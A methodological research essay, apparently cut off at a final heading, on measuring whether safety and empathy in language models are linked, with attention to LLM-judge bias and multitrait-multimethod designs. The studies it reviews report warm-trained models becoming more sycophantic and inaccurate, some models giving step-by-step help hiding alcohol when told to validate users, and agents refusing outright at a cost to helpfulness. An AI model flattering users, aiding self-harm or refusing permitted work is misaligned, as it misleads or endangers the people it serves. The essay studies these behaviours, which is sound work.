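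Controlling for a capability index can distort the correlation between scores that the index includes. Suppose the index is the average of a reasoning score and a knowledge score that vary equally. Among models with the same index, a higher reasoning score must come with an equally lower knowledge score, so the partial correlation between the two is −1, however closely the abilities are linked. If the index instead averaged 39 equally correlated benchmarks, the partial correlation between any two would be −0.03, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that reasoning and knowledge are unrelated.

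Safety has the same problem to a lesser degree. For the user who wants to double her sleeping tablets, safe advice requires knowledge of the maximum dose. A hospital choosing a model should count that knowledge towards safety, because bad advice endangers the patient whether it comes from carelessness or ignorance. But a researcher asking whether cautious models are also more empathetic would want to exclude the effect of that knowledge. The researcher could follow MASK's approach and ask each model about the dose in a neutral setting, then score its advice only if it answered correctly.

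## Do the dimensions move together when one is changed on purpose?

When researchers deliberately raise one quality of a model, the others often stay the same or fall. Warmer models have made more factual errors, and models trained to be safer have become worse at reasoning or completing tasks. These losses vary greatly with the model, prompt and training data. In one study, warmth and safety rose together.

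### What an intervention adds

In an intervention, researchers change something about a model and compare the result with the same model unchanged. Both versions have the same developer and nearly the same training, so these cannot explain a difference between them. A correlation across models may reflect differences in developer or training, and it can even have the opposite sign to the effect of changing one model.

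For example, suppose that developers who invest more in training make their models both safer and more empathetic, but that empathy itself makes a model slightly less safe:

empathy = 0.7 × investment + other causes

safety = 0.9 × investment − 0.3 × empathy + other causes

If every variable has a variance of 1 and the other causes are unrelated to everything else, safety and empathy correlate across models at 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.33. If a developer made a model more empathetic because of this correlation, its safety would fall by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of empathy gained.

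Interventions can still produce misleading results. A prompt meant to make a model warmer may also contain instructions to agree with the user. Further training on any subject can damage a model, so researchers need to compare a warmth-trained model with one that had similar training without the warmth.

Using the same judge to score different dimensions also remains a problem. If a prompt makes answers longer, a judge that prefers long answers would make both safety and empathy appear to improve in a before-and-after comparison, even though a prompt that lengthens every model's answers equally creates no correlation across models.

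### Opposite signs on one benchmark

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides data for both kinds of comparison. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an AI agent works with simulated tools, for example to change a patient's medication. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, using a different prompt for each.

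Before extra training, safer models also tended to be more helpful. Across the 28 model versions for which Plaut published scores, the correlation between safety and helpfulness is 0.39 when Qwen is the judge and 0.53 when GPT-5 mini is. Among the 19 versions of open-weight models, the correlations are 0.88 and 0.66, although ten of those 19 are variants of Qwen 3.

Plaut then trained four open models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of attempts at a task to train a model to favour the higher-scoring one. Some versions were trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one and then the other, and some for the average of the two. Across all these versions, the changes in safety and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.88 (R² = 0.77). Across the individual attempts in the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01).

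Plaut tested each trained model with the judge that had not supplied its training scores, so a model could not do well just by learning one judge's quirks. Plaut also removed every reference to safety from the helpfulness rubric. The original rubric essentially asked whether the agent had completed the task safely, which would have built a positive correlation between helpfulness and safety into the scores.

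The remaining definitions make a negative relationship between safety and helpfulness more likely. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that refuses outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Any general shift from acting to asking will therefore tend to move the two scores in opposite directions.

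An agent can score 3 on both safety and helpfulness by looking up the missing information before acting, so the trade-off is not inevitable. GPT-5.1 came fairly close, averaging 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with the Qwen judge. None of Plaut's trained models learned to look up the information and then act, even when trained on both scores at once. But the combined training used only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs of attempts, depending on the judge, compared with more than 10,000 for either goal alone.

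The R² of 0.77 also partly reflects the choice of training goals. Training some models only for safety and others only for helpfulness produces models at both extremes, and this wide range raises R².

The order of training also mattered. Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained in the reverse order kept 11% or less of the helpfulness gain on average. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. If the asymmetry is real, a single correlation between safety and helpfulness cannot describe it.

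### Telling a model to be supportive

Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, changed only the system prompt. They gave six models 80 invented messages about stress, body image, loneliness and substance use, in which users sought approval of, or help with, something unhealthy. The models answered with no system prompt, with an instruction to be supportive, empathetic and friendly, and with an instruction to make users feel deeply accepted and strongly validate their feelings. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, giving all six scores in one output.

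| Dimension | No prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic understanding | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Ethical safety | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Risk recognition | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Referral to other help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Boundary integrity | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

In Lalwani and Salam's results, empathy rose with the supportive prompt, while the average of the four safety scores barely changed, from 1.44 to 1.38. With the validating prompt, empathy stayed the same and safety fell to 1.04. Lalwani and Salam describe a trade-off between supportiveness and safety, but these scores do not show that empathy itself lowers safety. The scale may have hidden a further gain in empathy, since 1.85 is close to the maximum of 2.

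The validating prompt changed the substance of the answers. When a user who drank alone in a garage asked how to hide the bottles, several models gave step-by-step instructions. The researchers had asked for messages that a safe assistant should not simply agree with, so an instruction to make the user feel accepted conflicts with the right answer. Safety would probably fall less on ordinary messages.

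A halo effect in the shared judge, GPT-4o, would push empathy and safety scores in the same direction, so it cannot easily explain why they moved differently. It could help explain why all four safety scores fell by similar amounts. Ethical safety and boundary integrity had averages within 0.01 of each other under every prompt and nearly identical standard deviations, so GPT-4o may hardly have distinguished them. Its scores agreed reasonably well with the two authors' ratings of 144 answers, but that agreement doesn't show whether the safety dimensions are distinct.

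The effect of the same instruction also varied widely between models. Safety dropped sharply for Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed consistently safe.

#### Warm prompts and accuracy

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) measured empathy and accuracy on different datasets, so an impression of one answer could not affect both scores. GPT-4o scored empathy in answers to counselling questions, while most of the accuracy tests were scored against answer keys. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B with eight system prompts, which ranged from a ban on emotional language to an instruction to write like the user's closest friend.

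Warm prompts raised empathy in both models, but accuracy changed in different directions. GPT-4o mini's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39.0% to 64.6% with the closest-friend prompt, while its accuracy on a medical reasoning test fell from 43.4% to 21.7%.

Differences between the prompts other than warmth could explain much of this. The coldest prompt asks for concise answers, which may discourage a small model from working through a problem in steps. The closest-friend prompt is much longer, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the detail helped Llama structure its reasoning. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 73.2% to 62.0%. But TriviaQA requires an exact match, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if it is paraphrased in a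 chatty way.

GPT-4o mini lost almost no accuracy when told to be warm only about emotional topics. It scored 90.4% on mathematics and had its best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the best-known training experiment, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, which means they continued the models' training, on the rewritten conversations.

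The warm models made more mistakes on all four factual question tests. The error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models' answers were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase to 6.99 points.

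GPT-4o checked the answers for accuracy and GPT-2, a much older model, produced the warmth score, so no single judge scored both qualities. The warmth score measures whether a text is more likely, under GPT-2, to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues tested this metric on pairs of answers, the answer that people had rated more empathetic scored higher only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. But warmth and empathy are different qualities, and people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study separately confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

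After warmth training, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores on the GSM8K and MMLU capability tests hardly changed, except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU for the smallest model. An evaluator who measured safety only by refusals would have found no harm from the training.

#### Two controls with different answers

To check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These retrained models had error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals, so the researchers concluded that warmth had caused the damage.

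Shi and colleagues used a different control and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, either with the original replies or with warm rewrites. The effect of the rewriting is the result for the warm replies minus the result for the original ones. The table shows the average change across the three models, in percentage points except for empathy.

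| Test | Training on the original replies | Further effect of warm rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | −0.50 | +1.10 |
| GSM8K | −13 | +5 |
| TruthfulQA | −7 | +1 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | 0 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −5 | 0 |
| MASK (honesty) | −3 | +8 |
| Safe responses | −1 | −2 |

Ordinary ShareGPT training caused most of the decline in scores, and warm rewriting added more than a point of empathy with little or no further decline on average. Results differed widely between models, especially on MASK, where training on the original replies raised Qwen3's honesty by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 26. The MASK figures are also imprecise because the test has only 125 questions here.

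Neither control isolates warmth completely. The cold rewrites may have improved accuracy by teaching models to be direct, which would exaggerate the loss of accuracy from warmth when warm and cold models are compared. Ibrahim and colleagues also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o, so it may have changed less overall. The original replies came from an early version of ChatGPT, and rewriting them may have improved their quality as well as their warmth, which would make the loss look smaller. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a better control than either.

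The answer format may explain more of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer all four factual tests in their own words, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leaves a model little room to soften a correction or humour the user. Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their warm models did worse on open questions but kept most of their scores on structured tests.

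Some of Shi and colleagues' own evidence also suggests that warmth can reduce honesty. In a second experiment, they trained three models on 4,803 examples that matched the test topics, with replies that were either warm throughout or adapted in tone to each topic. All three models were less honest on MASK after the uniformly warm training (27%, 22% and 55%) than after the adapted training (42%, 51% and 62%). But the adapted replies were firm where users wanted agreement, so they probably differed in substance too. The experiment also had no version with a neutral tone, the control that Shi and colleagues say earlier research lacked.

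The two teams also seem to disagree about emotional users, but their results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Shi and colleagues found that emotional wording in a question made models *more* honest on MASK, by 5 to 24 points. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, found that a frightened opening made no detectable difference to a speech model's accuracy on MedQA. These results describe how one model reacts to emotion, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether emotion widens the gap between a warm model and the original. In their data, emotional wording of all kinds widened it by 1.4 points. The equivalent figure from Shi and colleagues' second experiment, averaged over two models and the four datasets that both teams used, is about 1 point, though a difference this small could easily be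 noise.

#### When warmth and safety rise together

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that the content of warm training conversations can determine how training affects safety. They trained four small models on ShareGPT conversations and tested them with harmful requests. Ordinary warm rewriting of the conversations made two of the models comply with these requests more often than before.

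In another version, they rewrote the users as blunt and sceptical, and the replies as warm but calming. All four models then became warmer and less likely to comply. Rewriting only the users also restored much of the models' safety, but left them as warm as before.

The choice of existing dataset also mattered. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on a public set of empathetic dialogues raised its compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 75%, while training it on conversations with disagreeable users lowered compliance to 36%. If warm replies in the training data usually go along with the user, a model may learn to be both warm and compliant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that people often soften the truth to stay on good terms.

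The safety gains are less certain than they look because one of the two safety tests counts an answer as harmful unless it contains the wording of a refusal. In Cheung and Yang's published example, the improved model is asked how to torture someone and apologises, says it doesn't understand the question, and offers to help if the user explains further. The test could easily count this reply as safe. The warmth score is the GPT-2 metric that did badly in Shi and colleagues' comparison. The calming replies also teach the model to set boundaries, so this experiment changed more than tone.

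### What safety training does to reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested how safety training affects reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model already trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. One set of replies, DirectRefusal, has the same brief thought before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, has long reasoning before each answer.

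| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning accuracy is the average score on three mathematics and science tests, graded against answer keys. A separate moderation model counted the harmful answers, so a shared judge cannot explain the trade-off. The trade-off also appeared in both directions, because reasoning training made the model far more likely to give harmful answers.

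Some of the reasoning loss that Huang and colleagues call a safety tax may come from training the model on short thoughts. DirectRefusal repeatedly shows the model a short, fixed thought where it used to reason at length. After this training, the model reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. The study did not include a control that trained the model on harmless questions with equally short thoughts, which would show how much of the loss is unrelated to safety.

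The trade-off between safety and reasoning also varied between models. For a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, SafeChain reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1% and lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only one point. SafeChain's examples come from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar data does less damage. For a third model, LIMO-32B, accuracy on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4% while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because this model lost accuracy without becoming safer, the loss cannot simply be a consequence of greater safety. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some tests.

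### Three generations of GPT

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared existing models instead of altering one. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations, five times each, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions.

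| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini differed more on crisis detection in one conversation, with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, than they did on average. GPT-4o's score dropped to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

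This evidence is observational, because the three models differ in size, design and training as well as generation. Two are small, while GPT-4o was full-sized. The study can show that two aspects of safety changed while empathy scores stayed similar, but not that better crisis detection caused the less cautious advice.

Keeman and Keeman call empathy statistically identical across the models, which is too strong a claim. If all 70 conversations per model are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o is roughly −0.13 to 0.33. That rules out a large difference but not a small one. The real uncertainty is greater because the 70 conversations are repeats of 14 scripts. This repetition also makes the *p*-values for the other two dimensions too small. Scores near 9 out of 10 also leave little room for improvement.

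The scores also come from a single commercial platform run by the first author's company, and nobody had yet compared them with experts' ratings. A general preference for one model would push its crisis detection and advice safety scores in the same direction, so it cannot explain why they diverged. A preference tied to style could explain it. If newer models say more, the judge might raise their crisis detection scores for noticing danger and lower their advice safety scores for offering too much advice.

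The changes did not show up in the platform's overall trust score, which is a weighted average of all six dimensions. GPT-4o scored 9.07 and GPT-5-mini scored 9.20, with no significant difference between the three models.

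## What study could separate real links from shared method?

Researchers can separate real links from shared method by measuring safety and empathy in at least two ways that have different biases. If an LLM judge scores safety and people rate empathy, the judge's preferences alone cannot make the two sets of scores correlate. Methods with different biases are hard to find, and a second LLM judge is often too similar to the first.

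### A worked matrix

Suppose an LLM judge and a group of people both score many models for safety and empathy. As in the earlier example, the construct accounts for 40% of the variance in each score (*t* = 0.4), the method for 30% (*m* = 0.3) and random error for the rest. The true correlation *ρ* between safety and empathy is 0.5, and people's biases are unrelated to the judge's.

Two constructs measured by the same method correlate at *tρ* + *m*, or 0.50. If they are measured by different methods, they correlate at *tρ*, or 0.20, because *m* applies only when the method is shared. Two measurements of one construct by different methods correlate at *t*, or 0.40. The diagonal shows the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement, *t* + *m*.

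| | Judge, safety | Judge, empathy | People, safety | People, empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge, safety** | 0.70 | | | |
| **Judge, empathy** | 0.50 | 0.70 | | |
| **People, safety** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | |
| **People, empathy** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Dividing 0.20 by 0.40 gives *tρ*/*t*, the true correlation of 0.5. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.50 gives the method's share, 0.30. Random error lowers both correlations in the ratio by the same proportion, so noisy ratings make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

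Real methods are rarely equally good. If *t* differs between scores, a slightly longer formula still works:

*ρ* = √(product of the two 0.20 cells / product of the two 0.40 cells)

This matrix fails one of Campbell and Fiske's tests because scores for the same construct from different methods correlate at 0.40, less than the 0.50 between different constructs scored by one method. The estimate of *ρ* is still exactly right. Researchers can therefore learn how two qualities are related even when method variance heavily affects the scores, provided the methods have separate biases.

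### When the methods share a bias

Now suppose that the judge's and the people's biases correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both rate long answers higher. This adds half of *m*, or 0.15, to every correlation between methods. The same-construct correlation rises to 0.55 and the different-construct one to 0.35, so the estimate of *ρ* becomes 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. If safety and empathy were unrelated, the estimate would be 0.27 instead of 0.

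The matrix now passes all of Campbell and Fiske's tests, because 0.55 is higher than both 0.35 and 0.50. The shared bias has made the evidence look stronger, even though it has also made the estimate less accurate.

### Do several judges solve the problem?

Many evaluators use a panel of judges from different companies and expect the judges' biases to cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such judges are. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

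The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/4.13), and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, which would be expected less than once if the judges were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and nine independent judges.

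Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on. Judging sentence pairs is also very different from judging empathy. But a similar calculation shows what happens when judges share preferences about models. The table gives the correlation between a panel's average safety and empathy scores when the two qualities are unrelated, with *t* and *m* as before and assuming enough scenarios to remove the random error.

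| Judges in the panel | Preferences unrelated | Preferences correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.27 |

Three judges are clearly better than one, but in the right-hand column most of the spurious correlation remains however many judges the evaluator adds.

#### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared language model judges with people on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored each answer. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs of individual raters.

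| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judges' consensus and people's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The last column estimates how well the average of very many such judges would correlate with the average of very many people. It is the judge–person correlation divided by the square root of the product of the other two columns.

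On language, two judges agreed with each other as much as two people did, but the judges' consensus correlated with the people's consensus at only 0.58. Squaring this gives 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variance in the judges' consensus is unrelated to what people agree on. An evaluator who looked only at agreement between judges could easily miss this. The judges did much better on task quality, which depends on requirements that a reader can check. Empathy is probably more like the subjective qualities, although nobody has shown this with the same method.

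Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that on the two subjective qualities, language and hallucinations, no panel of these judges would match a single person's agreement with other people, though the margin is small. Their figures correspond to correlations of about 0.40 for an unlimited panel and 0.43 for one person on language, and 0.43 and 0.44 on hallucinations. They extrapolated the panel's figures from five judges. One person is also a low standard, since the average of many people would reach about 0.73 on the same comparison. Adding people would therefore help far more than adding judges.

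#### Judges that disagree about what safety means

Panels have problems besides shared bias. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's answers. The questions covered safety, helpfulness, refusal, warnings, explanations and cultural sensitivity. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

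On English answers to requests involving violence, self-harm or crime, alpha for safety was 0.60. On answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made decisions about people, alpha was −0.04, even though the judges' verdicts matched 74% of the time. Verdicts often match by chance when most answers receive the same one. Two judges who each called 85% of answers safe at random would agree on about 75% of them.

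Alpha is lower partly because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement, and perhaps also because the answers all came from one model and did not differ much in safety. But the judges also seem to have used different definitions of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while GPT-4o mini, which had written the answers, gave all of them the same safety verdict. An average of these judges' scores would mix several ideas of safety, and its correlation with empathy could depend on which judges were on the panel.

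#### Modelling the shared errors

A statistical correction may remove some of the bias that judges share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *From many voices to one*, introduced a method called CARE, and *CARE* (2026) gives a fuller account. In its version for numerical scores, each judge's score is a sum:

score = weight × quality + weights × shared biases + the judge's own error

CARE estimates hidden quality and biases from the correlations among judges' scores, without human labels. It assumes that the factor behind the most shared variation is quality. In judges' scores of peer reviews, one of the remaining factors correlated at 0.49 with review length, which is consistent with a shared preference for longer reviews.

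The 2026 paper reports that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8%, compared with taking the judges' most common score on one dataset. Compared with averaging the judges' scores on that dataset, the reduction was 9%. The gain over averaging was also small on a dataset that asks which of two answers is safer. The better version of CARE was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% for averaging and 73.5% for an older method called MACE.

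The assumption about quality is riskiest where evaluators most need help. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data on acceptable language, most of the judges' consensus was unrelated to the consensus among people, so CARE might have treated a shared bias as quality. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify which factor represents quality.

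### Three ways to measure a simulated user

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's tests in full. The researchers told language models to act as particular people and measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways: a questionnaire, choices between actions in described situations, and open-ended written answers. They scored the choices with a fixed key and the open-ended answers with an LLM judge.

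For 75 public figures and fictional characters, the researchers ran 360 tests, covering six traits, three pairs of methods and 20 combinations of model and persona description. The correlation between two methods' scores for the same trait was clearly above zero in 99% of tests. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by one method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68% of tests. They held in 75% and 63% of tests on two collections of ordinary chatbot conversations.

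Results varied widely between traits, which can't be seen from the average. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination exceeded the within-method correlations in only 18% of comparisons. An evaluation of safety and empathy should likewise report results for each quality separately.

The pass rates may also be too high, because one language model supplied all three measurements of each persona. The models' choices in the described situations correlated at 0.80 with their own questionnaires but only 0.57 with personality ratings from public votes. For the open-ended answers, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.52. A bias shared across methods could explain these gaps, but so could noise in the public ratings, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. A general bias that affected every trait equally could not produce a pass by itself,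 but it could turn a narrow failure into a pass, as in the worked matrix.

### Self-reports, judges and people

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used methods that differ more. It covered 25 models from 17 developers and five qualities, including guardedness (roughly, caution and a readiness to refuse) and responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request). Each model described itself in a questionnaire. Three LLM judges then rated 2,500 of the models' answers, and 151 people rated 300 of them. No judge rated a model from its own company.

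| Quality | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The self-reports were very consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93 for every quality, but they barely agreed with people's ratings. People and LLM judges agreed fairly well, which is encouraging for using such judges and shows that the human ratings were not just noise.

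For responsiveness, if one underlying quality were the only link between the three measures, self-reports and people's ratings should correlate at 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, at least. They correlated at 0.18, which suggests that the judges and self-reports shared something that people's ratings lacked. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link between the judges and self-reports. With 25 models, however, the shortfall could be due to chance, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) before any correction for multiple tests.

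An evaluator who checked the responsiveness questionnaire only against LLM judges would have found good convergent validity, because only the comparison with a human measure cast doubt on the questionnaire.

### Factor models with method factors

A researcher with a larger matrix can fit a factor model that uses all the correlations at once. Each score is a weighted sum of a construct, a method and error:

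score = construct loading × construct + method loading × method + error

The software estimates the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix. The estimated correlation between the safety and empathy factors serves as *ρ*, and the method loadings show how strongly each judge or group of people affects each score. Because these loadings can differ from score to score, the model can account for a judge whose preference for length affects empathy scores more than safety scores.

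The study needs enough constructs and methods to give at least as many correlations as the model has unknowns. Two constructs measured by two methods give six correlations, but the general model has ten unknowns: eight loadings, a correlation between the constructs and a correlation between the methods. Three constructs measured by three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

The worked matrix shows why the shortage matters. These two sets of values produce exactly the same correlations of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.35:

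| | Construct share (*t*) | Method share (*m*) | True correlation (*ρ*) | Correlation between methods' biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods share a bias | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Methods are independent | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0 |

No amount of extra data on the same four scores could show which row is correct. A researcher has to add different methods or defend an assumption about the biases.

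Even with enough correlations, these statistical models often fail to reach a solution or return impossible values such as negative variances, especially in small samples. A few dozen language models from a handful of companies are a very small sample for estimating 24 unknowns. One common simplification treats human ratings as the reference and gives method factors only to the judges. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the method factors describe how the judges' ratings differ from human ratings. However, it also counts any bias in the human ratings as part of the construct.

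### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory asks how far a score would change if the evaluator had used other, equally acceptable judges or prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to apply it to LLM judges. In the basic design, every judge scores every response under every prompt wording, several times. The analysis then divides the variance into components:

- The response component is the difference between responses that holds across judges and prompts.
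- The judge and prompt components are differences in strictness.
- The response-by-judge and response-by-prompt components show how far judges and prompts put the responses in a different order.
- The remaining components cover more complicated interactions and variation between runs.

An evaluator can then predict how reliable a larger or smaller study would be. Suppose the variance components are 0.40 for response, 0.20 for response-by-judge, 0.10 for response-by-prompt and 0.30 for the remainder. With one judge and one prompt, the reliability for ranking responses is 0.40/1.00, or 0.40. It rises to 0.60 with three judges and one prompt, to 0.55 with one judge and three prompts, and to 0.75 with three judges who each use three prompts.

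These figures concern one quality at a time. To study a correlation, researchers need the multivariate version, which also estimates how each component of one score varies with the same component of the other. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for two types of essay task. If researchers applied it to models scored on safety and empathy, the model components would give the correlation between the two qualities. The model-by-judge components would show whether a judge that overrates a particular model's safety also overrates that model's empathy.

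Like the matrix, this analysis wrongly counts a preference that every judge shares as a real difference between models. With the figures from the worked matrix, a true correlation of 0.50 would again appear as 0.64.

Other failures come from leaving something out of the design. Zhu points out that repeated runs of one prompt measure only random variation in the judge's output, so measuring the effect of wording requires varying it, and three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. Anand notes that an evaluator with a single run cannot separate noise from the judge's real reactions to particular answers. Treating the judges as a random sample of possible judges lets an evaluator extend the conclusions to other judges, but a few popular models are hardly a random sample.

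### A full crossed design

A study of safety and empathy in health assistants could combine these ideas. Every model would answer every scenario twice, once with a plain template and once with an instruction to be supportive. Some scenarios would also appear as multiple-choice items, where the model picks the best of several prepared replies and is scored against a fixed key. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) proposes treating paraphrases, translations and role instructions as methods too. For example, if translating a prompt changes a model's answers but paraphrasing it does not, the instability is specific to translation.

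At least three judges from different developers would score every response under several wordings of the rubric. They would score each quality in a separate request, so that one score doesn't anchor the next. Excessive refusal would be a useful third quality to measure, because a general preference for cautious answers should improve safety scores but worsen scores for excessive refusal.

Clinicians would rate safety and a separate group would rate empathy, so that no rater's overall impression could affect both scores. The study should also include measures that do not use ratings. For safety, researchers could count answers that recommend more than the maximum dose. For empathy, they could show readers messages from two bereaved users and the model's two replies, and ask them to match each reply to its user. If the model gave everyone the same consoling paragraph, readers would do no better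 than chance.

Editors would rewrite some of the responses to have the same length and layout, and other people would check that the advice and consolation had not changed. Researchers could then change one part of the measurement at a time.

| Change | What a lower correlation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Different judges score safety and empathy | One judge's preferences had linked the scores |
| A judge scores safety and people rate empathy | The judges share a bias |
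| Models answer without the supportive template | Models' different reactions to the template had linked the scores |
| Judges score the style-matched responses | Length or layout had linked the scores |

The first two comparisons should use the ratio from the worked matrix rather than the raw correlations. Human ratings usually contain more random error than averaged judge scores, so switching to human raters would lower the raw correlation even if the judges had no bias.

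A correlation that survived every change could still come from general capability or common training. To find out whether making a model more empathetic also makes it safer, researchers would need to run an intervention and measure the results with the same set of methods.

#### How many models?

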